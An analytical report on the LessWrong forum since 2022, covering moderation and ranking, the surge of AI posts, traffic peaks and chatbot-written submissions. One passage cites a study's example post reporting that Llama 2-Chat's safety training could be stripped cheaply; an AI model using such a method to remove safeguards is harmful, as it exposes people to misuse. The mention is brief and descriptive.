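# AI posts, newcomers and machine-written submissions on LessWrong since 2022

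## What LessWrong is and how a post reaches its readers

LessWrong is an online forum founded to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), opened it in 2009, and it later became one of the main public venues for debate about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. Members publish long essays, comment on one another's work, and vote on both essays and comments. The non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure builds, runs and moderates the site.

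LessWrong calls its subject "rationality". The site's *New User's Guide* of May 2023, written by its lead administrator, says that one reasoning process is more rational than another if it tends to arrive at true beliefs and good decisions more often. One commenter objected that people can hold true beliefs without succeeding, and succeed without holding true beliefs. The administrator accepted that members dispute the definition but kept it as the most standard one.

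Newcomers are supposed to learn this way of thinking from the Sequences, the essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky began in 2006 on an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. The Sequences run to over half a million words, and a 2015 book edition collects about 400 of the essays. Regular users treat the contents as background knowledge. A typical idea is "conservation of expected evidence", a consequence of probability theory. If you can predict which way new evidence will move your opinion on average, you should have moved it already. Another is that beliefs should "pay rent", meaning they should tell you what to expect to observe. In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky estimated that about 15 percent of the material was original and called 60 percent standard positions.

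AI was a subject on LessWrong from the beginning, partly because of its founder, Yudkowsky. He had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he set up LessWrong as MIRI's property. A footnote in the *New User's Guide* describes one of his "ulterior motives": he hoped that people who reasoned better would think better about AI, at a time when the idea of dangerous machines struck most people as odd. The subjects are also connected intellectually, because asking what ideal reasoning would look like soon leads to asking how to build something that reasons ideally. A staff member wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) that one of the important lenses on rationality is "how would you build a mind that was optimally rational, from scratch?"

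Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, another prolific contributor, moved most of their writing elsewhere, and by 2015 activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak, according to *LessWrong*, a reference entry on the neighbouring EA Forum. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.

Lightcone is funded by donations and sells no advertising, so it has less reason than most website owners to chase page views. It does have a stake in AI, the site's main subject. The staff state on LessWrong's welcome page that their primary motive is to make the outcomes of powerful AI good. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, they also run the Alignment Forum, a linked site for AI safety research, and a conference campus in Berkeley, California.

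### From submission to the front page

LessWrong's staff write in its FAQ that they welcome posts on practically anything, so a newcomer could submit an essay proposing a test for whether an AI system is deceiving its users. Because the author is new, a moderator reads the essay before it goes live and may reject it, in which case it appears in a public section for rejected content. Approved users' posts and comments appear at once.

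Moderators then sort new posts, whoever the author is. They can mark a post as spam, leave it as a "Personal blogpost" or, if the author permits, give it "Frontpage" status. A Frontpage post should be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not depend on recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. The essay on deception would probably qualify, but a complaint about the moderators or a reaction to the week's news from an AI company would probably remain Personal. Personal posts are still public, but the main list on the front page omits them unless the reader ticks a box. Readers can also find them through the author's page, the full archive or the stream of recent comments.

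The essay also needs a subject label. LessWrong has six broad ones, called core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling (how things work, in any field), World Optimization (how to improve them), Community and Practical. Moderators make sure that almost every post has at least one, according to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, a staff announcement from January 2023. Readers can use the tags to see more or less of a subject. The tags can also be used to track each subject's share of posts month by month, but a post may carry several tags, so the six shares need not add up to 100 percent.

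Users then vote on the post, and the resulting score is its karma. An upvote is meant to express "I want to see more of this" and a downvote the reverse. Users also have karma, which is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, and the more they have, the more their votes count. An ordinary vote has counted for at most two points since February 2020, but members can also cast a "strong" vote, which is worth more. Comments have a second scale for agreement, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Posts have only the one scale, so a low score may reflect poor quality, an unpopular conclusion or a subject that voters are tired of.

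The weighting gives established members more say than new arrivals over what everybody sees, as the staff intend. Users with more than 50 karma can also moderate comments on their own Personal posts, and those with more than 2,000 can do so on their own Frontpage posts. The software automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can contribute.

Karma and age together fix the essay's place in the list of latest posts. The formula comes from Hacker News, a technology news site, and a staff post of April 2024, *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!*, gives it as follows:

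score = karma / (age + b)^a

The constant a controls how quickly a post sinks as it ages, and b stops a brand-new post from getting an enormous score merely because its age is close to zero. If a = 1.5 and b = 2 hours, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, a two-hour-old essay with 20 karma scores 20/8, or 2.5. A 23-hour-old post with 100 karma scores 100/125, or 0.8, so it ranks lower despite having five times the karma. It would need more than 312 karma to overtake the essay. Tag preferences change the karma used in the formula. If a reader has set a penalty of 10 points on AI, the software ranks the essay for that reader as though it had 10 karma instead of 20.

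The staff like this formula because voters can see exactly what their votes do. But they came to think it worked against one of the site's aims, being timeless, because the most important posts for a newcomer to read are unlikely to be from the past two weeks. So in 2024 they changed the default list for logged-in users. Half of it still follows karma and age, and the other half comes from a recommendation engine that learns from what each user opens, reads and votes on.

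In the first trials of that engine, clicks in the test group were 20 to 30 percent higher than in the control group, but the team found that the engine had achieved this by recommending the posts with the most sensational titles. The team then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and only a fifth to be less than 30 days old, which reduced clicks somewhat, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024). The author of a new essay therefore still depends mostly on the half of the list ranked by karma and age to reach readers, and votes in the first hours matter a great deal there.

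Moderators also mark about three Frontpage posts a week as "Curated" and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, more than half of the subscribers open the email.

### The Alignment Forum

Since the essay concerns AI safety, it may also reach the Alignment Forum. Alignment is the problem of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. LessWrong's team launched the Forum in October 2018 as a hub for technical work on that problem and to make it easier for new people to start doing such research, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The case for a forum over a journal was that immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking should help a young field that has not yet settled on its methods.

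The two sites share their software and database. Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, with an omega symbol beside the title and a separate karma score, but only some LessWrong posts appear on the Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts. Professional work on alignment was not enough to earn membership; several existing members had to be excited about a candidate's work. Outsiders could submit a piece directly and get a decision within three days. In the meantime, the piece appeared on LessWrong, where the administrators could see how people reacted.

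A newcomer's essay on AI would start on LessWrong and stay there, but it might also appear on the Alignment Forum if a Forum member or administrator liked it. The Forum is a selection of LessWrong's AI material that researchers can show to colleagues without having to explain the site's stranger topics. Growth in AI writing therefore shows up on LessWrong whether or not the Forum accepts any of it.

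### The "well-kept garden"

This sorting rests on a view of how online communities fail, which Yudkowsky set out in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay from the site's first weeks in 2009. In his account, a forum with good conversation attracts new people, including someone who lowers its quality. The regulars feel obliged to reply, and the forum becomes a little less enjoyable. The members with the highest standards, who also have the best alternatives, leave first, and the forum then attracts weaker recruits. No single contribution looks bad enough to justify banning someone, so a community that waits for a clear case acts too late.

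Yudkowsky thought educated people were especially prone to this mistake. They learn to abhor censorship at universities, where tuition fees and grades keep disruptive strangers out, and then apply the same principle to a website that anyone can enter. He wanted moderators to act early and ordinary users to downvote without agonising. He bet that when a comment seems poor but users worry that they merely disagree with it, it really is poor at least nine times out of ten.

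The evidence for all this is personal experience of mailing lists and early discussion groups, with no counts of communities that moderated strictly and died anyway. The argument also gives far more weight to what a forum loses by admitting a poor contribution than to what it loses by turning away a good contributor, who may never come back.

The staff nonetheless still use the idea to describe their job. The *New User's Guide* says they are putting more effort into tending the "well-kept garden" as press attention brings in new people, and it warns newcomers that the bar is particularly high for posts about AI. The standards are also unusual. Raemon, one of the site's moderators, told a newcomer in a comment on the welcome page that much academic work would not fit either, because it lacks background assumptions about reasoning and argument that the community cares about.

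### Three changes, and who recorded them

Three developments since 2022 have strained this arrangement. From April 2022, posts about AI outnumbered all others. Newcomers arrived in large numbers once AI became front-page news. And from 2025, a growing share of what people submitted was written by chatbots, which run on text-generating systems called large language models (LLMs).

In 2023, a user commenting on LessWrong's *New User's Guide* thought it inaccurate to tell newcomers that the site is about rationality when most of the posts they will see are about AI. Another user replied that LessWrong is primarily its archive and only secondarily its current feed. Both views have some basis, and counting new posts can only show what is in the feed.

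Sources on the topics of posts include counts by core tag, analyses of the posts' text, and staff announcements of changes to the front page. Information about newcomers comes from traffic data and moderators' records. The sources on machine-written text are the public page of rejected submissions, the site's rules on LLM writing, and tests of detection software. Users have also described why they stayed or left, and surveys and citations give some idea of the site's influence on the wider debate about AI risk.

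Most of this information comes from the site's own staff, who have reasons to present the site well. The 2024 fundraising appeal sought about $3 million, and its author's personal view was that no organisation had reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe more cost-effectively in the previous five years. The appeal also includes unfavourable information, reporting that many measures of activity had peaked in 2023. Outsiders can check some of the record because the site's code is open, its posts are available through a public data interface, and anyone can read the rejected submissions. They have to rely on what Lightcone publishes for the number of visitors.

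## Post counts and text analysis: how AI became the main subject

In October 2022 a LessWrong staff member published *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, which counts roughly two years of posts with karma of zero or more by month and topic, using the site's core tags. No core tag covered more than 30 percent of posts during 2021. The number of AI posts rose sharply in April 2022, while most other topics stayed at about the same monthly level. By October the front page was almost entirely about AI much of the time.

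Leaving out posts with negative karma probably made little difference. In *lesswrong 260509*, an open dataset of the site's public posts up to May 2026, only 4.1 percent of posts have a negative score. The staff member also found that raising the karma cut-off increased AI's share, so weak posts that voters ignored can't explain the whole surge. The AI posts weren't necessarily better, though, because a post on a popular subject can collect more votes than an equally good post on a subject few people follow.

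The other topics' share of posts fell even though the number of posts on them did not. Suppose the site gets 100 posts in one month, 30 of them on AI and 20 on rationality. A few months later it gets 100 posts on AI and the same number as before on everything else, for a total of 170. Rationality still has 20 posts, but its share has fallen from 20 percent to under 12. A regular who seeks out every rationality post has as much to read as before, but a visitor who looks at only 20 random posts would expect to see two or three on rationality instead of four. If AI posts also tend to get more karma, AI's share of the front page will be even larger than its share of posts.

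### How reliable are the tags?

This count depends on who applies the tags and how. In *The Core Tags*, Ruby (2020) promised that moderators would decide which core tags applied to every post, and described the tags as mostly exclusive, with some overlap. If moderators did this, the monthly series covers nearly every post and counts few twice. Ruby's list used the label "AI Alignment", which is narrower than today's "AI", and the staff now also use a classifier to apply core tags automatically. Both changes complicate comparisons over many years, but they are less likely to explain a one-month jump.

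Users also complained about tagging errors that would make AI's share of posts look too small. One reader who had hidden everything with the AI tag still saw AI posts. Some had only a narrower tag, such as machine learning. Others were new posts that no moderator had tagged yet, since tagging could take a few hours.

Another user, however, commented on the staff's post that they had analysed six months of LessWrong posts and found that about 25 percent were related to AI. That is below the upper limit the staff gave for any topic's share of posts in 2021, so it is hard to reconcile with a site dominated by AI. The user may have counted only posts centrally about AI, or may have used a larger total that included event notices and other posts the staff left out. Someone replied that the comment seemed to be missing a link, and without a method there is no way to choose between these explanations.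 The staff's count deserves more weight because its rules are known, but their post shows the 2022 surge only in a chart of monthly totals and does not give AI's share as a percentage.

### Why April 2022?

The staff member's explanation, offered as an impression, was that events in April and June 2022 suddenly convinced many people that the danger was real, and that they wrote posts as they worked out what to think. In April Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which treated failure to solve alignment as almost certain and urged people to improve the odds anyway. In June he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Two impressive AI systems also appeared in April: PaLM, a large language model from Google, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making images from written descriptions.

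The staff member's other explanation was recruitment. SERI MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and Refine, a smaller incubator for such researchers, had started to produce people who worked on AI safety full time and needed somewhere to publish.

The jump in AI's share of posts came almost eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it, though it may have kept the share high. The staff had published their count well over a month before the release.

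*AGI Ruin* also appeared too late to have caused the April jump, though it could have helped sustain the increase. The other possible causes, Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, PaLM and DALL-E 2, all appeared within about a week of one another, so a monthly total cannot show which of them people were reacting to.

Several users doubted that new AI systems had much to do with the increase in AI posts. One pointed out that established alignment researchers already expected rapid progress, so DALL-E 2 was unlikely to have shocked them. Another, an undergraduate, supported the recruitment explanation from personal experience. The student had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after posting only once in the previous four years, because funding and an internship had made full-time work possible. The year's advances in AI had not greatly changed the student's views.

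A third user blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement had built large programmes to draw people into AI safety, and the general advice at its conferences in late February and March 2022 was to go to LessWrong for AI. This user first thought the staff's chart showed a jump in March, before Yudkowsky's post "Death With Dignity", which would have counted against the post as the trigger. The user later corrected this, saying that the rise came after the post. The correction weakens the argument, but people who heard the advice in March might well have started posting in April. Someone else added that newcomers were being told to post on LessWrong to get noticed by employers.

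A user who looked at recent AI posts found that only about 15 percent of their authors were members of the Alignment Forum, and an alignment researcher had the impression that many of the posts came from people new to the field or thinking of joining it. Both observations fit the recruitment explanation, but they would also fit if frightening news had brought in people with no connection to any programme. Another commenter said that the more selective Alignment Forum had also seen an upsurge, so newcomers probably did not account for all of the increase.

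LessWrong's tag counts show roughly how much people wrote explicitly about each proposed cause. In August 2026, 11 posts carried the PaLM tag and 29 the DALL-E tag, compared with 217 for ChatGPT. The mentoring programme, now called MATS, had 372 posts, Refine had 34, and AI Safety Camp, another training programme, had 119. By comparison, the AI tag had 20,017. The counts for these narrower tags understate each cause because users apply them unevenly. Someone alarmed by PaLM could write about how soon dangerous AI might arrive without mentioning PaLM, and a MATS graduate may post for years without using the programme's tag.

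AI still dominated six months after the jump in April 2022. If people had only been reacting to a few events in one week, the number of AI posts should have fallen back once they had responded. A steady supply of new researchers or new AI systems would produce the longer surge. The most plausible explanation is that the events of early April set off the jump and recruitment helped to keep the numbers up, but nobody has tested this properly. The posts in *lesswrong 260509* include dates, authors and full text, so an analyst could check how many of the AI posts from April 2022 were by first-time authors, how many linked to Yudkowsky's essay, and how many came from people who later joined a training programme.

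### The comparison with Hacker News

Hacker News, the technology news site whose ranking formula LessWrong borrowed, is a useful comparison because its users are also technically minded and saw the same product announcements. If PaLM and DALL-E 2 were enough to change what such people talk about, discussion of AI should have risen sharply there in April 2022 too.

AI took off on Hacker News about ten months later. Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the company Fractal, examined 24,910 stories that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he found 39 AI stories in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023. He found 337 in just the first half of the third quarter of 2025.

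Accounts of Perkel's analysis disagree about what caused the 2023 jump. Gizmodo connects it with the discussion that followed ChatGPT. faun.dev's short summary, *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, puts the take-off after GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The quarterly figures do not favour GPT-4, because the jump came in the first quarter of 2023 and only the last 18 days of that quarter followed the release. beekthos (2026), in *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, searched the titles of new submissions for the word "AI" and found that the share containing it first passed 5 percent in February 2023, the month before GPT-4's release. GPT-4 may have sped up a rise that had already begun.

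LessWrong changed first on either dating. The April 2022 product announcements are therefore a weak explanation on their own, and causes particular to LessWrong's circle, such as Yudkowsky's essay and the recruitment of alignment researchers, are more likely. This inference is uncertain because LessWrong's members had spent years discussing what rapid AI progress would mean, so the same announcement could have alarmed them but only amused programmers on Hacker News. A search for "AI" also misses headlines that mention only DALL-E or OpenAI, so it might miss a small increase in April 2022.

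The change also went further on LessWrong than on Hacker News. In 2026 the word "AI" appeared in 14.4 percent of new Hacker News titles, up from 10.9 percent in 2025. When beekthos widened the search to include terms such as "LLM" and "GPT" and the names of models and companies, the 2026 figure was 21.9 percent. The share on LessWrong is at least twice that.

### The share since 2022

No monthly or yearly series like the staff's has appeared for 2023 to 2026. The newest figures are running totals for the whole life of the site. In August 2026 LessWrong's list of tags had these numbers beside the six core tags:

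| Core tag | Posts | Share of the six totals |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 | 43.8% |
| World Modeling | 8,043 | 17.6% |
| Rationality | 5,966 | 13.0% |
| Practical | 4,742 | 10.4% |
| World Optimization | 4,072 | 8.9% |
| Community | 2,881 | 6.3% |

The percentages are shares of labels, not posts, since a post can have several labels or none. The share of posts is the 20,017 divided by the number of posts on the site. The dataset *lesswrong 260509* contains 45,933 posts, which also gives about 44 percent. This figure is approximate because the dataset includes only posts that an anonymous visitor could find. It also stops in May 2026, three months before the tag count, so the true share was slightly lower.

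A lifetime total also hides how much has changed, because it mixes recent posts with those from the years when AI was a minority interest. Some arithmetic gives an idea of the recent share. Call the fraction of all posts written before 2022 f, and assume that 30 percent of those were about AI, the most that the staff's ceiling for 2021 would allow if it also held for earlier years. The AI share x of everything since then has to satisfy

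0.44 = 0.30 × f + x × (1 − f)

If half of the posts are from before 2022, AI's share of posts since the start of 2022 comes to 58 percent. That share is about 53 percent if 40 percent of the posts are from before 2022, and 65 percent if 60 percent are. All three figures would be higher if AI's share in the early years was lower than assumed. AI has therefore probably accounted for more than half of new posts since the start of 2022, and its share in any single recent year could be well above that average. The calculation cannot show whether AI's share was still growing in 2026 or had levelled off.

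### What the posts about AI risk discuss

The kinds of AI posts may have changed as their number grew. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study posted on LessWrong, examines whether the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed what people there worried about. The researchers collected posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year either side of ChatGPT's release. They found 901 posts by 454 authors and analysed 884 of them.

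After reading a small selection closely, they distinguished two ways of describing the danger. "Abstract" risk, in their terms, comes from a future AI pursuing its own goals. The paperclips in the title refer to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. One of their examples of abstract risk is a post arguing that a randomly chosen plan for some superhuman technological feat would very probably kill everyone if carried out, even if nobody involved meant harm. "Tangible" risk comes from people misusing existing systems, for instance to write malware or build bombs. Their example is a post reporting that anyone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could strip the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chatbot model that Meta had released for download.

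To sort all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each kind of risk. They then used a small language model to convert sentences and posts into lists of numbers, which lets a computer measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Each post received a score for each kind of risk:

score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest model sentence) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32)

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.50 to its closest "tangible" sentence and an average similarity of 0.20 to all the tangible sentences. Its tangible score is 0.35 + 0.06, or 0.41. If its figures for abstract risk are 0.45 and 0.25, its abstract score is 0.39. The post counts as tangible because its tangible score is higher. The researchers also recorded the difference between the two scores, here +0.02, to measure how far each post leaned one way.

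On the simple either-or measure, tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent in the year after. The researchers preferred a stricter analysis that dropped every post whose winning score was below 0.35, which left 55 percent of the posts. In that group the average lean moved towards tangible risk by 0.044 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers call this medium to large, but by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If you picked one post from each year at random, the later one would be more tangible about 61 percent of the time. For GPT-4 they found a smaller shift of 0.29 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the posts with the highest scores. The two comparisons share most of their months, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

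The team checked the program's sorting by hand on 40 posts, and the program matched their joint verdict on 85 percent of them. Before discussing the cases, the coders agreed with one another on about 80 percent, which suggests that many posts mix the two kinds of risk. With only 40 posts checked, the program's true accuracy could be from about 71 to 93 percent.

The vocabulary poses a more serious problem. One of the model sentences for tangible risk is about making ChatGPT produce harmful content, and it uses the product's name. Once ChatGPT existed, an abstract argument that used it as an example would move closer to that sentence, and the closest match makes up 70 percent of the score. Part of the measured shift may therefore come from the new name rather than from a change in what people worried about. Rerunning the analysis with product names removed from the posts and the model sentences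 would show how much.

Posts from the "before" year may also have been unusually abstract, in which case some of the later change would have happened without ChatGPT. That year includes both of Yudkowsky's 2022 essays, which are among the most abstract writing on AI risk, and the replies to them. A longer run of posts from before 2022 could show whether the year was unusual, but the study has only about one month of them.

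The researchers also conclude that LessWrong had not split into two camps, because up to 94 percent of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure is hard to believe. The 454 authors wrote 901 posts, about two each, so 94 percent could have written both kinds only if almost everybody had written exactly two posts, one abstract and one tangible. The calculation may have counted a single mixed post towards both categories. The overlap fell to 2.3 percent when the researchers counted only the clearest posts, but few authors would have had more than one post left. Neither figure is good evidence of whether the site had split.

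The study gives reasonable evidence that one part of the site's AI writing shifted modestly towards discussing present-day misuse, though about 60 percent of the posts still leaned abstract in the year after ChatGPT's release. It leaves out most posts under the AI tag. By August 2026, according to LessWrong's list, the AI Risk tag had 1,572 posts, about 8 percent of the AI total. Almost as many, 1,493, were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models.

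### How many posts are about governance?

A topic's measured share can depend heavily on who is counting, as in an argument between two LessWrong users about AI governance, meaning laws, policies and institutions for managing AI. One user disputed a post's suggestion that the site neglected the subject, and guessed that governance and outreach made up around 15 percent of all submissions. This user then classified a sample of AI-tagged posts in a spreadsheet, marking 34 percent as clearly about governance or relevant to it and another 12 percent as possibly so.

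The other user judged the same list by title and got 12 to 15 percent, or 9 to 13 percent without the post that had started the argument. The percentages fit a list of about 33 posts, so the first user saw roughly 11 clear cases and the second saw four. They were applying different rules. The first user included any post with a bearing on AI policy, while the second wanted posts that were recognisably about policy. They differed, for instance, over a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI news. The first user counted it because Mowshowitz's posts nearly always discuss policy somewhere, while the second, going by the title, put it down as a maybe.

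The site's own AI Governance tag gives a lower figure than either of them. In August 2026, 1,132 LessWrong posts carried the tag, under 6 percent of the site's AI posts. That total covers the site's whole history, and some relevant posts may lack the tag. Estimates of governance's share of AI posts therefore range from under 6 percent, based on the tag, to 46 percent, if the first user's doubtful cases count. Even if the 33 posts were a random sample, the first user's 34 percent would be consistent with a true share between about 20 and 50 percent.

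The AI tag has the same problem. An essay for alignment researchers on how to reason about unprecedented risks could reasonably be tagged AI, Rationality or both, so a generous tagger will record a higher AI share than a strict one. The staff's finding about April 2022 is less affected because it compares neighbouring months. Tagging alone could explain the jump only if moderators had become much more generous with the AI label in that one month, and nothing suggests that they did.

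## Traffic data: how many people came, and when

Post counts show what LessWrong's members write about, but most visitors never write anything. Lightcone tracks visitors with Google Analytics, which runs a small program in each visitor's browser and reports how many people came and what they opened. The staff have published figures from it only occasionally. They did so in April 2023 while explaining why moderation would become stricter, and in late 2024 and December 2025 while asking for donations.

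### What the figures count

Suppose someone reads two LessWrong posts on a phone at lunchtime and opens three more on a laptop that evening. Google Analytics will record five page views. It will record two sessions, because a session is a single visit and normally ends after half an hour without activity. It will probably also record two users, since it identifies returning visitors mainly by a small file stored in the browser, and the phone and laptop each have their own. It can also undercount users, because many ad blockers stop it from running, so some of the site's more technical regulars may be missing from the data.

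Users in this sense include people without accounts. One admirer of the site said in 2023 that they read it three to five times a week without logging in. Another long-time reader commented on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the April 2023 announcement in which the staff described the influx of newcomers. This reader had recently opened an account to vote and was commenting for the first time, partly to earn a point of karma. The dates of the account and the first comment therefore don't show when they began reading the site. The staff likewise noticed that some people with old accounts were posting for the first time because AI now felt urgent.

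Moderators use "new user" in yet another sense. In the same discussion, one of them explained that the term covered people who had never posted or commented, and people who had done so a couple of times but no moderator had yet approved them. Someone whose account was years old could therefore still count as a new user.

Few of LessWrong's visitors take part in the site. In 2024 the staff put its yearly audience at around 3 million users and guessed that between 3,000 and 30,000 of them, or 0.1% to 1%, were active by the standards of social networks. Even fewer people write posts, so a small group can sharply raise the number of posts without any change in the size of the audience. In November 2025, about 212 of the site's 748 posts came from writers at Inkhaven, a month-long programme at Lightcone's campus whose 41 participants had to publish something every day.

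### The 2023 peak

At the beginning of April 2023, LessWrong's traffic was double what it had been a year earlier. The increase is more impressive because the site was already busy in spring 2022, when Yudkowsky had just published "Death With Dignity" and the number of AI posts was rising sharply. But the 2023 figure came during an unusual burst of publicity. A staff member warned that LessWrong did not get a link from a major news outlet every week, then added that perhaps it would from now on.

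Later that month the staff were debating whether measures like this would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year. They wanted stricter moderation in place before a larger wave arrived. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal reported that most measures of activity had grown four- to fivefold since 2017, and that many had peaked in 2023 in a spike that was "now over". A lasting fivefold increase within 2023 alone would be very hard to reconcile with those figures.

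The appeal attributes the spike to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and his TIME magazine article of 29 March 2023, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. These events span nearly ten months, so their dates help to separate their effects.

ChatGPT's release fits best. It came just before the year of the peak, and the staff treated it as the start of the influx. When a user with an old account and little karma asked whether a new voting restriction would apply to them, a moderator replied that it would probably cover accounts from roughly the previous four months, "i.e. when ChatGPT was released". According to the announcement, the change in who was joining had become much more extreme "in the past few months", which is too early for the TIME article to explain.

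Yudkowsky's article probably produced a short burst of traffic at the end of March and in early April. The moderators saw its effect directly, because people turned up to call them doomsday cultists. But its share of the burst is harder to determine. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the article, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems had appeared one week before it. Someone who had just read about all three might have searched for the risks of AI and landed on LessWrong, which the staff said did well in search results.

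*AGI Ruin* is the weakest of the three explanations for a peak in 2023, since it had been online since June 2022. It could have raised traffic in 2022 and then given later arrivals something to read and share. Lightcone Infrastructure also quotes John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who judged from occasional conversations that "Death With Dignity" might have been the main reason for most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023. Wentworth was talking about people who changed the direction of their work, who would be a tiny fraction of several million visitors. Most of those visitors had probably never heard of the essay, so it could have brought in many of the site's future researchers and still barely affected its traffic.

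The new visitors probably differed from earlier ones, although the traffic figures cannot confirm it. A staff member theorized that people used to find LessWrong through related blogs or AI research, and so were likely to suit it, but that once AI was in the news, people could arrive with no interest in the site's approach to reasoning. The moderators had a similar impression of the people signing up, who seemed to have come to discuss AI without necessarily accepting any particular standards of argument. That impression is based on people who posted or commented, so it may not hold for the much larger number who only read.

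### Did the EA Forum have the same peak?

The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and many people read both it and LessWrong. If LessWrong's growth had been part of a general boom in online discussion among people worried about the long-term future, the EA Forum should have grown at the same time.

The EA Forum peaked earlier. Its monthly totals of posts and words were highest in August 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for the importance of future generations. Votes and comments peaked in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and members discussed the collapse at length. Activity then fell somewhat in the first half of 2023, while LessWrong was dealing with its influx.

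Overall activity on the EA Forum fell below its 2022 level despite more interest in AI. By mid-2023, AI safety accounted for a larger share of the forum's posts than any single topic had before. Roughly a third of each month's authors were posting for the first time, about the same proportion as in the previous few years.

The contrast suggests that LessWrong's 2023 peak had its own causes, and public curiosity about AI is the obvious candidate. People searching for the subject could find years of writing about it on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. The EA Forum also covers global poverty and animal welfare, and the FTX scandal had damaged effective altruism's reputation. But the comparison is rough, because the EA Forum's figures are for posts, words, votes and comments, while the doubling on LessWrong was in traffic. Visitor numbers for both sites over the same months would allow a fairer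 comparison.

Lightcone Infrastructure thinks the FTX collapse also reduced traffic and activity on LessWrong, though much less than on the EA Forum. If so, the collapse began lowering the numbers in the same month that ChatGPT began raising them, and the rise the staff saw in April 2023 would understate the effect of the news about AI.

### The record year of 2025

In December 2025 the staff reported that 2025 was the site's biggest year yet, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more sessions and page views. The totals were 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, or 5.2 page views per user.

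In a footnote, however, the staff warned that AI agents had made Google Analytics much less reliable. These agents can operate a web browser on someone's behalf, and Google Analytics may count them as people. The staff thought the figures overstated the increase by a factor of about two. With that correction, the number of users rose by about 50 percent, and sessions and views by about a third. If the 2024 count was accurate, roughly a million of the 4.2 million "users" in 2025 were software.

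Robot traffic has also been a problem for other websites. RePEc (2026), a free index of economics research, recorded 12.2 million views of its article summaries in January 2026, a record it called "doubtful" because of robots. Its maintainers had tried for a long time to correct the count and given up, but they still trusted their count of 373,807 full-paper downloads. A similar approach on LessWrong would give more weight to actions that are harder for a visiting robot, such as voting from an established account.

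The 2025 figures are also difficult to reconcile with the staff's estimate from the year before:

| Site and year | Users | Page views | Page views per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2024 estimate | about 3 million | about 20 million | 6.7 |
| LessWrong, 2025 | 4.2 million | 22 million | 5.2 |
| AI 2027 website, 2025 | about 5 million | about 10 million | 2.0 |

According to the table, LessWrong's users increased by 40 percent and its page views by only 10 percent. The reported growth rates can be right only if 2024 had just over 2 million users and about 13 million views. The earlier estimate may have been a loose yearly average, perhaps including some of the 2023 spike. The 2025 totals come from a post published before the year was over, but a few missing weeks would not explain the difference. Lightcone's audience probably grew in 2025, but the increase could be anywhere from modest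 to very large.

It is less certain that 2025 had more human visitors than 2023. The chart the staff published with their claim compared 2025 only with 2024, when the spike had passed. If 2023 had over 50 percent more users than 2024, 2023 would still be the record year for human visitors after the staff's correction.

Page views per user fell in both versions of the 2024 figures. This could mean that many of the new visitors, or software, looked at a page or two and left. It doesn't necessarily mean that people read less. Lightcone helped to build the website for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. That site had only two page views per user, but the scenario is mostly one very long page, and visitors spent about nine minutes each on the site. LessWrong's 2024 estimate included 12 million minutes of reading, or four minutes per user for the whole year,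 so most of those users can't have finished even one of the site's longer essays.

### How many people did chatbots send?

The staff mentioned a new source of visitors in 2025, chatbots that recommended LessWrong as one of the best places to talk about AI. These recommendations seemed to be sending "hundreds to thousands of people our way every day". Chatbots were also writing many of the submissions that moderators had to reject.

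The range is too wide to show how much of the growth chatbots caused. At 300 people a day, they would have sent about 110,000 people over the year, and at 3,000 a day about 1.1 million. The corrected increase in users was about a million, so chatbot referrals could account for anywhere from a tenth of it to nearly all of it. These estimates assume that every referral was a different person and that chatbots sent nobody in 2024, and both assumptions make the chatbots' contribution look larger than it was.

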